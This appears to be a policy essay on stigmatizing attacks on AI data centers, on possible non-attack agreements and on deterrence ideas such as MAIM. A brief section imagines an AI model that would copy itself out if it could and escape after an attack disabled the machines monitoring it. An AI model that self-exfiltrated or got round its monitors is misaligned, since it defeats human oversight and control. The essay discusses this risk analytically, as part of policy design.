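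The risk of radiation still mattered at Barakah, since the Council would probably not have held an emergency meeting about a generator fire at a factory. The possibility of a disaster seems to draw attention to an attack, but whether governments condemn it depends more on who the attacker and its allies are.

A sceptic can reply that whether governments condemn attacks matters less than whether attackers hold back. The most durable part of the nuclear norm protects working power reactors, where radiation is the greatest danger. The other reasons that governments gave in 1981, protecting inspections and the right to peaceful nuclear energy, did not prevent attacks on Iran's enrichment plants. A norm protecting data centers would have to rely on weaker reasons like these. This is a better objection than the original spillover argument because, even if governments condemned attacks on data centers,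 there would be reason to doubt that attackers would listen.

### Hospitals and monuments

The law protects hospitals and cultural monuments even though neither contains anything that could contaminate a neighbouring country. It protects hospitals because their patients are vulnerable and because every army has wounded soldiers of its own. A 1954 treaty protects important monuments, artworks and archives on the grounds that their loss harms all of humanity. In 2016 the International Criminal Court sentenced Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi to nine years in prison for his part in destroying shrines in Timbuktu, Mali.

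Each of these reasons applies to some data centers. A data center that runs a hospital's systems supports vulnerable people, and one that holds the only copy of a country's historical records serves as an archive.

The comparison with hospitals and shrines is weaker on military value. A hospital or shrine usually does little for an army, so an enemy gives up little by sparing it. A data center may contribute much more to a war. A hospital can lose its protection, after a warning, if an army uses it to attack its enemy. If a hospital's software runs in a data center, the people who run that software may not know that an army uses the data center too.

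### What people lose when a data center burns

Losing a data center can interrupt payments, transport and government services, including for customers abroad who depend on the building. Moffet and Travers say that Amazon Web Services has over 900 data centers in more than 50 countries and serves millions of companies and governments. An attack on a data center therefore has a kind of spillover, but the outage usually ends once engineers restore the service or move it elsewhere.

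A data center's work can often be moved elsewhere. RUSI points out that Ukraine expanded its digital public services while under Russian bombardment, and that Estonia keeps a "data embassy", a backup of important state records in another country. Contaminated land can't be moved, and parts of the area around Chernobyl are still closed four decades after the accident.

Hendrix, writing in Diplomatic Courier, says the deeper purpose of protecting nuclear plants is to prevent irreversible harm. Data loss can also be irreversible. An accidental fire at a South Korean government data center in September 2025 destroyed a large store of civil servants' files that had no outside backup, and the attacks in the Gulf left some customers' data unrecoverable. However, backups can prevent most such losses at a modest cost, while people living near a reactor have no comparable way to protect their land.

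Deaths are possible too. SMEX warns that hospitals without access to patient records could give the wrong medicines or miss operations. Governments may find it hard to predict such harm, because most do not know in detail which critical services depend on which cloud sites, according to RUSI.

Data centers therefore release nothing comparable to radiation. An attack on one can cause widespread and occasionally permanent harm, but the harm is usually temporary and much easier to prevent than harm from radiation.

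### Could a dangerous AI system escape?

An attack on a data center could release something dangerous, although this is speculative. Suppose a developer is running an AI model that would copy itself to outside computers if it could. Separate machines monitor the model and block its connections. A cyberattack that disabled those machines but left the model running might let it escape. A missile strike could have a similar effect if thieves copied the model in the confusion, or if the developer hurriedly moved it to a less secure site.

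The comparison with a reactor is otherwise poor. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat when the power fails, but an AI model stops when its chips lose power. Destroying the building would normally stop any copy running there. An attack could cause a "release" only if the model were able and inclined to cause serious harm, the controls failed before the model did, and the model had somewhere else to run. Developers could reduce the risk by making the model shut down whenever its monitoring fails.

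Even if governments came to fear this kind of escape, that fear would mainly support a rule against tampering with safety controls. It would be a weaker reason to forbid destroying the whole data center. The danger might also give a frightened rival a reason to destroy the model.

### What helps a stigma to form

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that danger alone does not create a stigma. Tannenwald notes that about 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Radiation did not become a major public concern in the United States until the 1950s. The stigma grew as campaigners, the UN, the Soviet Union and non-nuclear states attacked the bomb's legitimacy, and as each year without a nuclear attack made using the bomb seem less normal.

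The same is true of chemical weapons. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995), the political scientist Richard Price asked why they carry a stigma when many other new weapons do not. He looked for the answer in the meanings people had attached to them. Opponents of gas could draw on an older prohibition on poison.

Five conditions seem to help such a stigma form. The scores below are rough judgements.

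| Condition | Working power reactors | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line | Fairly strong | Weak |
| Visible harm | Strong | Weak |
| States that gain from restraint | Strong | Moderate |
| Advocates | Strong | Weak, but growing |
| Attackers who feel they must deny or justify attacks | Strong | Weak to moderate |

After a projectile hit the grounds of Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant in March 2026, the IAEA's Grossi warned of crossing the "reddest line" in nuclear safety, according to *IAEA’s Grossi Says Iran Nuclear Plant Strike Risks Crossing ‘Reddest Line’* (David Dalton, 2026). That line is clear in the case of a direct hit on a running reactor, which would be hard to mistake for anything else, though near misses leave room for argument.

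There is no clear line against attacking data centers. Tannenwald describes two competing views of nuclear weapons: that their morality depended on how they were used, and that any use was wrong. The second view prevailed, perhaps partly because it was simpler. Current law on data centers is closer to the first, since a building's protection depends on what an army does there, which outsiders usually cannot check. A rule against ever attacking a data center would be much clearer, but armies would have to spare computers that help their enemies fight.

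Campaigns against a practice tend to do best when it visibly injures innocent people and the cause is obvious. Photographs of people maimed by land mines helped persuade more than 120 states to sign a ban in December 1997, although the United States refused. Chernobyl and Fukushima similarly strengthened the fear of damaged reactors. Most people who noticed the Gulf attacks through their phones saw a failed payment or an app that would not load. If a hospital lost its records in an attack and a patient died as a result, the harm would be much more serious, but people might still blame the hospital for having no backup.

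Governments can also try to hide the harm. After 1945, the US War Department played down evidence of radiation sickness, apparently because officials feared that people would compare the atomic bomb with poison gas. Advocates for protecting data centers would need a similar comparison, and an attack on a city's water supply is probably a better one than an attack on a reactor, at least for data centers that run essential services.

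In June 2025, governments near Iran contacted Grossi directly about the danger to Bushehr. They stood to gain from restraint because they had an interest in the reactor's safety, even if they disliked its owner.

Many states would also gain from protecting data centers. According to Moffet and Travers, 45 percent of the world's data centers are in the United States, so the strongest military power has a great deal to lose if attacks become normal. This is a more promising start than the nuclear taboo had, since the United States spent years opposing efforts to ban the use of nuclear weapons. But American forces reportedly bombed data centers in Tehran, so the United States may want its own data centers protected without promising not to attack those of other countries.

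**Advocates.** Soon after its founding, the UN set up a commission on atomic energy, which gave opponents of the bomb a permanent forum. In 1950 an appeal to ban nuclear weapons attracted 500 million signatures, though it also served Soviet strategy. Grossi has persistently spoken out against attacks on reactors. After the Barakah strike, he called such an attack "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo", AFP reported.

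No international agency does this for data centers. SMEX has taken up the cause, and UNIDIR suggests using the UN's new cybersecurity forum to discuss how to protect infrastructure that civilians and armies share. The cloud companies have the money and contacts to campaign, but they also sell computing to armed forces, so many people would distrust their appeals to spare civilian infrastructure.

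**Denial and justification.** Price (2013), written after a large chemical attack in Syria, argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo. Both sides denied using the weapons, and many governments and members of the public were outraged. Russia and Ukraine similarly deny attacking the Zaporizhzhia plant. In June 2025 an Israeli military official mistakenly said that Israel had attacked Bushehr, and Israel quickly retracted the statement. Israel may simply have wanted to be accurate, but a false report that it had struck a working reactor was also embarrassing.

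Iran's Revolutionary Guards, by contrast, announced their attacks on Amazon. They said the sites supported enemy forces, so they saw some value in giving a reason. But an attacker who expected serious condemnation would be more likely to deny the attack than to announce it.

### The best case for a stigma

The most promising basis for a stigma is that many countries depend on the same cloud companies, so an attack on one data center can disrupt businesses in countries outside the war. UNIDIR also warns that an army's computing may be spread across neutral states, so an enemy trying to cut it off might attack those states and widen the war. Neutral governments have good reason to oppose attacks on data centers, whichever side they prefer, because hosting one could bring missiles onto their territory.

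Such governments could begin to build a stigma without the great powers' agreement. They could condemn each attack specifically as an attack on civilian computing, and demand that the attacker explain how the building was being used for military work. This would require no new law, and it would make it harder for attackers to justify a strike with a vague claim about "supporting the enemy."

Shared dependence, however, restrains only the states that share it. American sanctions keep Iran out of much of the Western cloud market, so Iran lost little by attacking Amazon. States with less access to a shared cloud may be more willing to bomb it. Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's data centers even though both have their own to lose, which suggests that mutual vulnerability does not always restrain states once they are at war.

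### The best case against

The biggest obstacle to stigmatizing attacks on data centers is their military use. RUSI reports that Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield management system on a public cloud, and that Amazon hosts Maven, an American system that helps commanders choose targets. According to ICT4Peace, AI-assisted systems reportedly helped US forces identify and prioritize about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. The Intercept suggests that server farms may now have the same status as factories that build bombs and warplanes. People under bombardment are unlikely to think it shameful to attack the computers used to help choose targets, even if a bank uses the same building.

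This does not rule out a stigma. People could still condemn attackers who have no evidence of military use or who cause excessive harm to civilians. But the law already prohibits roughly these attacks, and a rule with so many conditions is hard to turn into a simple feeling that attacking a data center is wrong in itself.

Data centers are also unpopular in many of the places where companies build them. The Modern War Institute notes that some of the larger ones consume up to five million gallons of water a day, and residents often fear higher electricity bills. Some people also see AI as a threat to their jobs. This hostility would make it harder to recruit campaigners, but it is a smaller obstacle to a stigma than the military use of data centers. Many people who dislike nuclear power stations still don't want anyone to bomb them. However, they have a reason to protect the plants because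 they fear a nuclear accident, while someone who dislikes a data center may not mind losing it.

Amazon's data centers have already been attacked, and Georgia Tech expects them to remain targets because disrupting them disrupts both armies and societies. Governments could still reverse this trend, as Price's argument about Syria suggests, but only if they treat the next attack as a violation. The American Legion (2013) similarly argues that someone must uphold the norm against chemical weapons after a violation, or violations may become routine. It contrasts the Obama administration's response to Syria with the Reagan administration's efforts to play down Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s.

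The chemical weapons taboo survived that neglect, but it was already decades old. No comparable norm protected data centers when Iran attacked them in March 2026. Few governments treated the strikes as unacceptable, so they may have done more to set a precedent for further attacks than to stigmatize them.

The obstacles to stigmatizing attacks on data centers as a whole seem to outweigh the factors in favor. A stigma is more plausible against destroying computers that hospitals or water systems need, when the attacker can't show that the computers had a military use. It could grow out of existing condemnation of attacks on those services. A good early sign would be a government condemning such an attack by one of its own allies.

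## Which AI facilities could a non-attack agreement cover?

An agreement would probably work best if each government listed the data centers it wanted to protect and kept military work out of them. Negotiators could also choose sites by size, or by whether the sites are open to inspection. The Geneva talks on nuclear facilities failed largely because governments could not agree on how to decide which facilities to cover.

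### A 300-megawatt campus under four rules

Suppose a company runs a data center campus that draws 300 megawatts. Commercial cloud services use 70 percent (210 megawatts), training a frontier model uses 20 percent (60 megawatts), and an army uses 10 percent (30 megawatts). The table shows what four possible rules would protect. The 100-megawatt threshold is invented.

| Rule | Everything in one building | Army in a separate building |
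|---|---|---|
| **Function:** no military work | Nothing | The other 270 megawatts |
| **Size:** more than 100 megawatts | The whole campus | The whole campus, if it counts as one site |
| **Inspection:** open to agreed checks | Nothing, unless the army admits inspectors | The other 270 megawatts |
| **List:** whatever the government declares | The whole campus, if listed | Whichever buildings the government lists |

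### Function

The IAEA resolutions of the 1980s protected nuclear installations "devoted to peaceful purposes". A similar rule for computing would protect data centers that do only civilian work.

Ghana has proposed something close to this. *Protection of civilian telecommunication/ICT infrastructure in situations of armed conflict* (2026) is its draft resolution for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The draft names data centers as an essential part of the world's digital infrastructure and would affirm that such civilian infrastructure "is presumed to be a civilian object entitled to protection" in armed conflict. It states that it does not change the conditions under which an object loses protection. Ghana argues that governments with different views on targeting can therefore support the same principle.

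The draft would therefore give the campus roughly the same legal protection as current law, and a building shared with the army could still be a military objective. The draft's main effect would be political, since an attacker would find it harder to treat a data center as a target without giving evidence.

A stricter, hypothetical version would give a data center complete immunity as long as it did no military work. The owner of the campus could qualify by moving the army's 30 megawatts into a separate building, far enough away that bombing one building would not wreck the other. A dishonest owner could leave the army's work where it was and record the intelligence analysis as an ordinary commercial contract.

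Clusters that train frontier models are harder to classify, because a developer may sell the same model to banks and to the army. If possible military use disqualified a site, the agreement would cover almost no frontier clusters. If only present use counted, a cluster could keep its immunity while training a model that the army planned to adopt the following month.

### Size

A size rule for data centers is also an extrapolation, based on the Geneva draft of 1990, which would have covered reactors above a certain heat output. Electricity is a convenient measure of size because outsiders can estimate it from a site's substations and cooling equipment.

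A threshold of 100 megawatts would cover the campus whatever work it did. It would also cover a purely military data center of the same size, but not a small one that held a hospital's records. Size is a poor guide to civilian harm. In 2021, a fire at a Strasbourg data center far smaller than a frontier campus took down more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Moffet and Travers.

Negotiators could instead protect only sites *below* 100 megawatts. This might appeal to governments that want to protect ordinary cloud services but keep the option of sabotaging a rival's largest training clusters. The 300-megawatt campus would be unprotected, but its owner could gain protection by splitting it into four 75-megawatt sites linked by fibre-optic cable.

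Computing power is an alternative measure. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But that threshold applies to a model, and a developer can train one model in several buildings. A limit in megawatts is easier to apply to a building, though the parties would have to revise it regularly as chips become more energy-efficient.

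### Inspection

An inspection rule would protect only sites that accept agreed inspections. This rule is also hypothetical, modelled on IAEA safeguards and on Resolution 533, which concerned attacks on "safeguarded" facilities. It would give owners a reason to let inspectors in, but the bombing of inspected sites in Iran has weakened that reason.

The campus owner could open the cloud and training buildings to inspectors. The army would almost certainly refuse to let foreigners examine its computers, so it would need to keep them in a separate building.

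Checking what a data center computes would be difficult. Nuclear inspectors can count and weigh uranium to find out whether any has been removed, but a computing job can stop before inspectors arrive and restart after they leave. Permanent monitoring would be harder to evade, but commercial customers and the developer of the frontier model would worry about their secrets.

Inspectors could more easily check physical facts, such as how many AI chips a building holds, how much electricity it uses and whether it is connected to a military network. UNIDIR asks whether the existing duty to protect civilians already requires armed forces to keep their computing physically separate from civilian computing. If governments agreed that it does, inspectors could focus on checking that separation.

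AI has no equivalent of the IAEA to do this work. Two rivals could inspect each other's sites, but each would suspect the other of using the visits to choose targets. A team from neutral countries might be more acceptable, although it would need expertise concentrated in a few companies.

### Lists

A list rule, also hypothetical, would follow the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan. Each government would declare which sites it wanted to protect, so the two sides would not have to agree on a definition of a civilian data center.

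A state could abuse the agreement by listing every military computing site it has. To discourage this, each side could list the same number of sites, so that every military site listed would take the place of a civilian one. Dalton suggests equal numbers for dams in India and Pakistan, and he also thinks that adding dams could set a precedent for including other critical facilities.

Large data centers, like power reactors, are easy to find on satellite images, so listing them would reveal little about their location. But images cannot show who uses the computers, so a rival would learn from the list which sites a government was willing to call civilian.

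Listing protected sites would also draw attention to the ones left off. If a government listed 45 of its 50 largest campuses, its rival would look more closely at the other five. Governments might respond by moving military work into small, ordinary-looking data centers, which would then come under suspicion instead.

Combining a list of buildings with a ban on military work in them would avoid some of these problems. The owner would move any military work into a separate building, and the government would list the others. Inspections could come later if the two sides trusted each other enough. Until then, a government could still cheat, but leaked documents or a former employee could reveal that it had broken its promise about a particular building.

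### How quickly a site can change its work

AI chips that answer customers' questions can often train models too. If the chips have fast enough connections to one another, switching them to training mainly requires software changes and might take hours or days. If half of the cloud's 210 megawatts supplied such chips, the owner could raise the power used for training from 60 to 165 megawatts without any change visible by satellite.

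Older data centers would take much longer to convert. According to the Modern War Institute, a rack of AI chips can need more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. Cooling AI racks would require a major overhaul, which may be impractical at many sites.

A rule based on percentages of civilian and military work could therefore be out of date within a day. An annual list would be better based on whether an army has its own building and network, because that changes more slowly. Governments could also promise, as India and Pakistan do, to report changes when they happen.

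### Power, cooling and chip factories

An attacker can shut down a data center without hitting the computers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. An agreement would achieve little if it didn't cover this on-site equipment.

Equipment outside the fence is harder to include, because a substation that supplies the campus may also supply an airbase. A dedicated power plant is simpler, since negotiators could treat it as part of the site. The Modern War Institute, for example, describes a proposed campus in Utah with its own nine-gigawatt power station and gas pipeline.

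Negotiators might deliberately leave the shared grid out of an agreement. Unlike a nuclear plant, a data center that loses power usually stops working and keeps its data. If an army has a lawful reason to stop the military work on a campus, civilians would be better off if it cut a cable than if it bombed the building. But civilians could still suffer badly if the cable also supplied a hospital, or if the data center ran the water supply.

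Chip factories probably need a separate agreement. They take years to build, and they supply civilian and military customers around the world, so destroying one could do more lasting damage than destroying a data center. If an agreement protected only data centers, a government determined to slow a rival's AI might attack the factories instead. But advanced chip-making is concentrated in Taiwan, which China claims. Including the factories in the same agreement as data centers would bring that dispute into the negotiations and might well cause them to fail.

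### Cyberattacks

Malicious software could ruin the campus as thoroughly as a drone could. Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation that breaks nothing physical counts as an "attack" under the law of war. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, describe a broad interpretation that counts disabling a system as an attack and also protects essential civilian data. A new agreement could adopt that interpretation, but it would have to exempt spying, which the major powers are very unlikely to give up.

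A 2024 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment suggests that a cyber treaty could ban certain effects instead of listing the types of infrastructure that states may not attack. Governments may conclude from such a list that they can attack everything else. For the campus, governments might promise not to interrupt services that civilians need to survive. Hacking that disabled only the army's servers would keep that promise, but a drone strike that burned down a shared building would probably break it. However, an attacker often cannot tell which services an attack will interrupt.

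### Data centers on another country's soil

Suppose an American company builds the same campus in Abu Dhabi with Emirati investors and rents 10 percent of it to the US armed forces. If a treaty covered sites on each party's territory, the Emirates could list the campus, though the Emirati government might not know about the military work. If the treaty instead covered sites owned by each party's companies, the United States could list it, but Emiratis would own part of it and Emirati law would apply there.

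The question matters because President Trump announced agreements in 2025 to build frontier data centers in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings argues that the United States should decide which types of work can go to which countries. Services that answer users in real time work better near those users, while training depends much less on location. American companies could therefore keep frontier training and military work at home and run civilian services in the Gulf, which would make the Gulf sites much easier to list as civilian.

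The simplest arrangement may be for the host government and the operator to declare a site together. The host would promise that no foreign army used the listed buildings, and the operator would have to keep that promise. This would protect the site only from governments that joined the agreement. An agreement between the United States and China, for example, would not protect it from an Iranian drone attack.

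The Emirates could seek a separate agreement with Iran, but they have less to offer than the United States does. American and Israeli forces bombed data centers in Tehran, so Iran would want a promise from the United States and Israel.

Malaysia may be a more promising place to start. The Modern War Institute reports that American and Chinese companies are both investing heavily in data centers in Johor, next to Singapore. The United States and China would each have something to lose there if attacks on data centers spread. Malaysia could ask both to recognize a list of civilian sites, and could ban military work as a condition of building there.

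### Which governments could begin

The United States and China have the most advanced AI programmes and have recently started to discuss the risks. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with an exchange due by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

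These are modest steps. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that they include no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which aimed to reduce secrecy and prevent accidental escalation.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed, at their November meeting in Shenzhen, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement concerns how armed forces use AI and does not directly address whether they may bomb AI data centers.

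The incident channel could still be useful for data centers. If an explosion or a cyberattack shut down a large training cluster, its government would want to know quickly whether a rival was responsible. Experts in an unofficial American–Chinese dialogue warn of a similar problem with nuclear command networks. If an AI system interfered with one, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The two governments could agree to report serious incidents at large data centers through the channel, and discuss a list only later.

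The United States would find it hard to negotiate over which AI facilities a rival must spare before deciding which ones it was prepared to defend. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that the US government has made no clear commitments about protecting privately owned frontier AI systems or about the consequences of attacking them.

Smaller governments have moved faster. In spring 2026 the United Arab Emirates proposed a resolution at the ITU's Council on behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan, and the Council adopted it by consensus. The resolution (ITU, *Resolution 1436*, 2026) condemns Iran for attacking telecommunication services and submarine cables but does not mention data centers. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls it the agency's first clear condemnation of attacks on civilian communications infrastructure (*ITU Council Adopts Historic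 UAE-Led Resolution Condemning Iranian Attacks*, 2026). Iran's Foreign Ministry (2026) rejected the allegations and objected to the resolution's political content.

Ghana wrote its draft partly to avoid such arguments. The draft names no attacker, takes no position on any particular war and would apply to everyone. Ghana submitted it for the ITU's November 2026 conference in Doha, where 179 member states agreed on priorities that included AI and resilience (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*).

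The ITU is a good place to state a general principle, but it has no authority over the law of war. The UN's cybersecurity forum is better suited to discussing what armed forces may do. The ICRC has asked the forum's working groups to consider how to better protect data centers that military operations may endanger, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*. The Emirates, Ghana and Malaysia could take a proposal to the forum without waiting for the great powers. They could start by publishing lists of their own civilian data centers, promising to keep military work out of them, and inviting other governments to promise not to attack them.

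## Would it be desirable to put AI facilities off limits?

A rule protecting data centers that do only civilian work would probably do more good than harm. Clusters that train frontier models are a harder case, because some strategists think only the threat of attack can restrain a reckless project. A compromise would be to protect a cluster as long as its owner lets inspectors in and obeys agreed limits. The bombing of inspected sites in Iran suggests that the details of such a compromise would matter a great deal.

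### How protection could make people safer

The worst danger is that a strike on a data center starts a war between nuclear powers. Most American and Chinese data centers are on home soil, so bombing one would mean attacking the country itself. If the building also processed military intelligence, the victim's leaders might think the attacker was trying to blind them before a much larger attack.

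Fear of a strike can also make a programme more dangerous. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concluded that Israel's raid pushed Iraq into a determined and secret effort to build a bomb. An AI developer that expected an attack might similarly rush to finish, leaving less time for safety tests, or move its computers into a bunker. It might also hide the project, which would prevent outside experts from testing the model.

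Many civilians depend on services that run in these data centers, as the outages in the Gulf showed. This is a weaker reason to protect a cluster that only trains models, since no bank or hospital would lose service if it stopped. But the owner may run ordinary cloud services next door, which an attack could also disrupt.

Protection could also make inspection possible. Inspectors would learn which buildings hold the most important chips and how power reaches them, and a government that feared an attack would be reluctant to let anyone collect this information. Any treaty limiting AI would probably need inspections, so even people who want very strict limits have a reason to protect the sites that accept inspection.

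### What a blanket rule might shield

Suppose a developer is close to building an AI system that it may be unable to control, and its government refuses to intervene. People in every other country share the risk. If their governments have promised never to attack a data center, they have given up what may be the last way to stop the project. Nuclear power plants rarely pose this problem, because leaving a reactor alone is almost always safer for neighbouring countries than bombing it.

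A blanket rule would also weaken any ban on superintelligence. A government that broke the ban might face sanctions or lose its supply of chips, but it would know that its existing computers were safe from attack.

Armed forces could exploit the rule too. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that data infrastructure will be key to connecting the Pentagon's long-range munitions, missile defences and drones (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, commanders would have a strong incentive to put that infrastructure in buildings the enemy had promised not to bomb. Requiring armed forces to use separate buildings would help only if someone could check that they did.

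These objections assume that governments would obey the rule in an emergency. A government that believed a rival's project was about to kill its whole population would probably attack anyway, and others might forgive it. The rule would then mainly prevent strikes with weaker motives, such as slowing down a competitor. However, leaders can sincerely but wrongly believe that their nation's survival is threatened, so an unwritten exception for emergencies could excuse many bad decisions.

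### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a deterrence regime, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), that depends on AI facilities remaining open to attack. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system, so the rivals have reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. A state that expects sabotage should decide the race is not worth starting. They also think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

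The sabotage would follow a ladder of increasingly serious steps:

1. Spies find out how far the project has got.
2. Saboteurs covertly disrupt it, perhaps in ways that look like accidents.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centers or the systems that support them.
4. Armed forces attack the data centers physically.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to understand these steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general war. They also advise states to build data centers far from cities. An attack would then kill fewer civilians, which might make leaders more willing to order one. The advice suits training clusters better than cloud services, which often need to be close to their users.

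A norm against attacking AI facilities would rule out bombing them, which is the most severe threat that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on for deterrence. MAIM might still work if the norm prohibited bombing but tolerated covert sabotage, which is roughly how governments treated attacks on Iran's nuclear programme before 2025. It could hardly work if the norm prohibited both.

### Doubts about escalation and dispersed training

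MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. That retaliation would answer an attack nobody could miss, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack in peacetime because of what a rival's computers may be about to produce. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), published by the American research organisation RAND.

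The ladder also doesn't guarantee that a conflict would stop at a particular step. The victim of a cyberattack might respond with missiles. A supporter of MAIM could argue that this danger discourages anyone from racing towards superintelligence, but it also discourages the state that is supposed to carry out the sabotage. If both governments believe that an attack would probably lead to nuclear war, a threat to attack is hard to believe.

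Another problem is that a developer can train a model at several sites. Google used more than one data center to train the first version of Gemini Ultra, and in 2025 the research group Epoch AI judged that even a 10-gigawatt training run could be spread over sites thousands of kilometres apart. Losing one site would then slow the work but might not stop it. To be sure of stopping it, an attacker would have to bomb many sites, and the victim could easily take that for the start of a full-scale war.

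A dispersed project can still be detected. According to the Modern War Institute, training can take more than 100,000 AI chips, which need buildings, power and cooling wherever they are. But an observer can't tell from the buildings how capable the model is. An attacker also has to strike before the developer copies the finished model elsewhere, so it may have to act while the evidence is still weak.

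Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy that relies less on stopping a rival. They want the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI, without trying to restrict the pace of AI progress. Their strategy would fit well with a non-attack agreement because it still works if the rival's project succeeds. It would be less useful if that project produced a system nobody could control.

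In a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) faster could make relations between rivals more stable. AGI usually means AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. If Kreps is right, sabotage could prolong a dangerous period in which each side has to guess what the other is about to achieve. But racing ahead would be a poor way to reduce uncertainty if the main danger is losing control of the system.

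### Did a Washington think tank propose bombing Chinese data centers?

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Some accounts of the report were alarming. For example, the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* says CNAS suggested strikes to prevent China from achieving AGI first.

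CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) makes milder recommendations. It recommends that the United States hold "a scenario exercise to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, and creating diplomatic channels with China about AI. None of its nine headline recommendations mentions military strikes.

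Stokes did discuss such strikes, though. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems, and that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions". According to the Chinese news site Guancha, Stokes said at an online event in early September that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He also warned that bombing would cross "a major threshold" in relations between the two countries. He seems to want the government to study strikes in advance, including preventive ones, without recommending that it carry one out.

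Studying a strike could make one less likely, because an honest exercise might show that American forces could not find all the important sites, or that China would almost certainly retaliate. But Chinese officials cannot know the results of the exercise, and they may respond to it by hiding or hardening their data centers.

The reaction to the report was hostile. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said it would be extremely reckless to attack Chinese data centers because of what they might do in future, and warned of a war between two nuclear powers. The Chinese outlet Guancha acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but said that openly discussing such attacks poisons the atmosphere, and described the data centers as civilian infrastructure. This is a small sign that a stigma could form, though Guancha would probably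 have objected to the bombing of almost anything in China.

Much of the analysis in the CNAS report weakens the case for a strike. CNAS finds that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. It also finds that AGI is not yet the main goal of China's AI community, and that its arrival may be neither sudden nor observable. An American president might therefore struggle to know whether a strike was necessary or already too late.

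The United States faced a similar choice in the 1960s, when officials in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear programme, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one the next month. The two countries did not go to war over it, and they established full diplomatic relations in 1979. AGI could prove more dangerous than a Chinese bomb, but this case suggests that a government should be wary of assuming it could never live with a rival's new technology.

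### Treaties that keep force as a last resort

Other people would keep the option of a strike to enforce a worldwide ban. In a 2023 essay for Time magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by air strike. His aim differs from that of a state trying to stay ahead of China, because the moratorium would also bind the country enforcing it.

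Researchers at MIRI later drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would limit the size of training runs and require monitoring of large groups of AI chips. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, other members could take "protective actions", with force as a last resort after measures such as trade restrictions.

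A ban that a determined government can ignore is not much use if a single violation could kill everyone. However, a treaty cannot create a right to use force against a state that has not joined, even to uphold such a ban. The UN Charter also takes precedence over other treaties, so the enforcers would still need a valid claim of self-defence or the approval of the Security Council, which China, Russia or the United States could veto. Claiming self-defence against a training run would mean treating it as an actual or imminent armed attack, which few international lawyers would accept today.

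Force would also work unevenly as a penalty. A coalition might be able to destroy a secret cluster in a small country, but it could not bomb American or Chinese data centers without risking a nuclear war. The treaty would therefore depend on the two strongest AI powers choosing to obey it, while other members lived under a threat that those two did not really face. Cutting off chip supplies or shutting down machines under supervision would be safer penalties and might be enough if governments used them early.

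A treaty of this kind can coexist with a rule against attacks, because a government that accepted the treaty's limits and inspectors would reasonably want a promise that nobody would bomb its computers.

### Protection that a site can lose

An agreement could require each government to declare its large training clusters and open them to inspectors, in return for a promise from the other members not to attack the declared sites. A site would lose this protection if inspectors proved a serious breach and the owner did not correct it. These terms would give honest governments a reason to accept inspection without giving a dangerous project permanent immunity.

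If a site loses the extra protection the agreement gave it, that should not amount to permission to attack. The UN Charter and the law of war would still apply, so an attacker would need a lawful reason to use force and a lawful target. A badly worded agreement could obscure this, and a government that wanted to attack might then present the inspectors' finding as permission.

### What Iran shows about conditional protection

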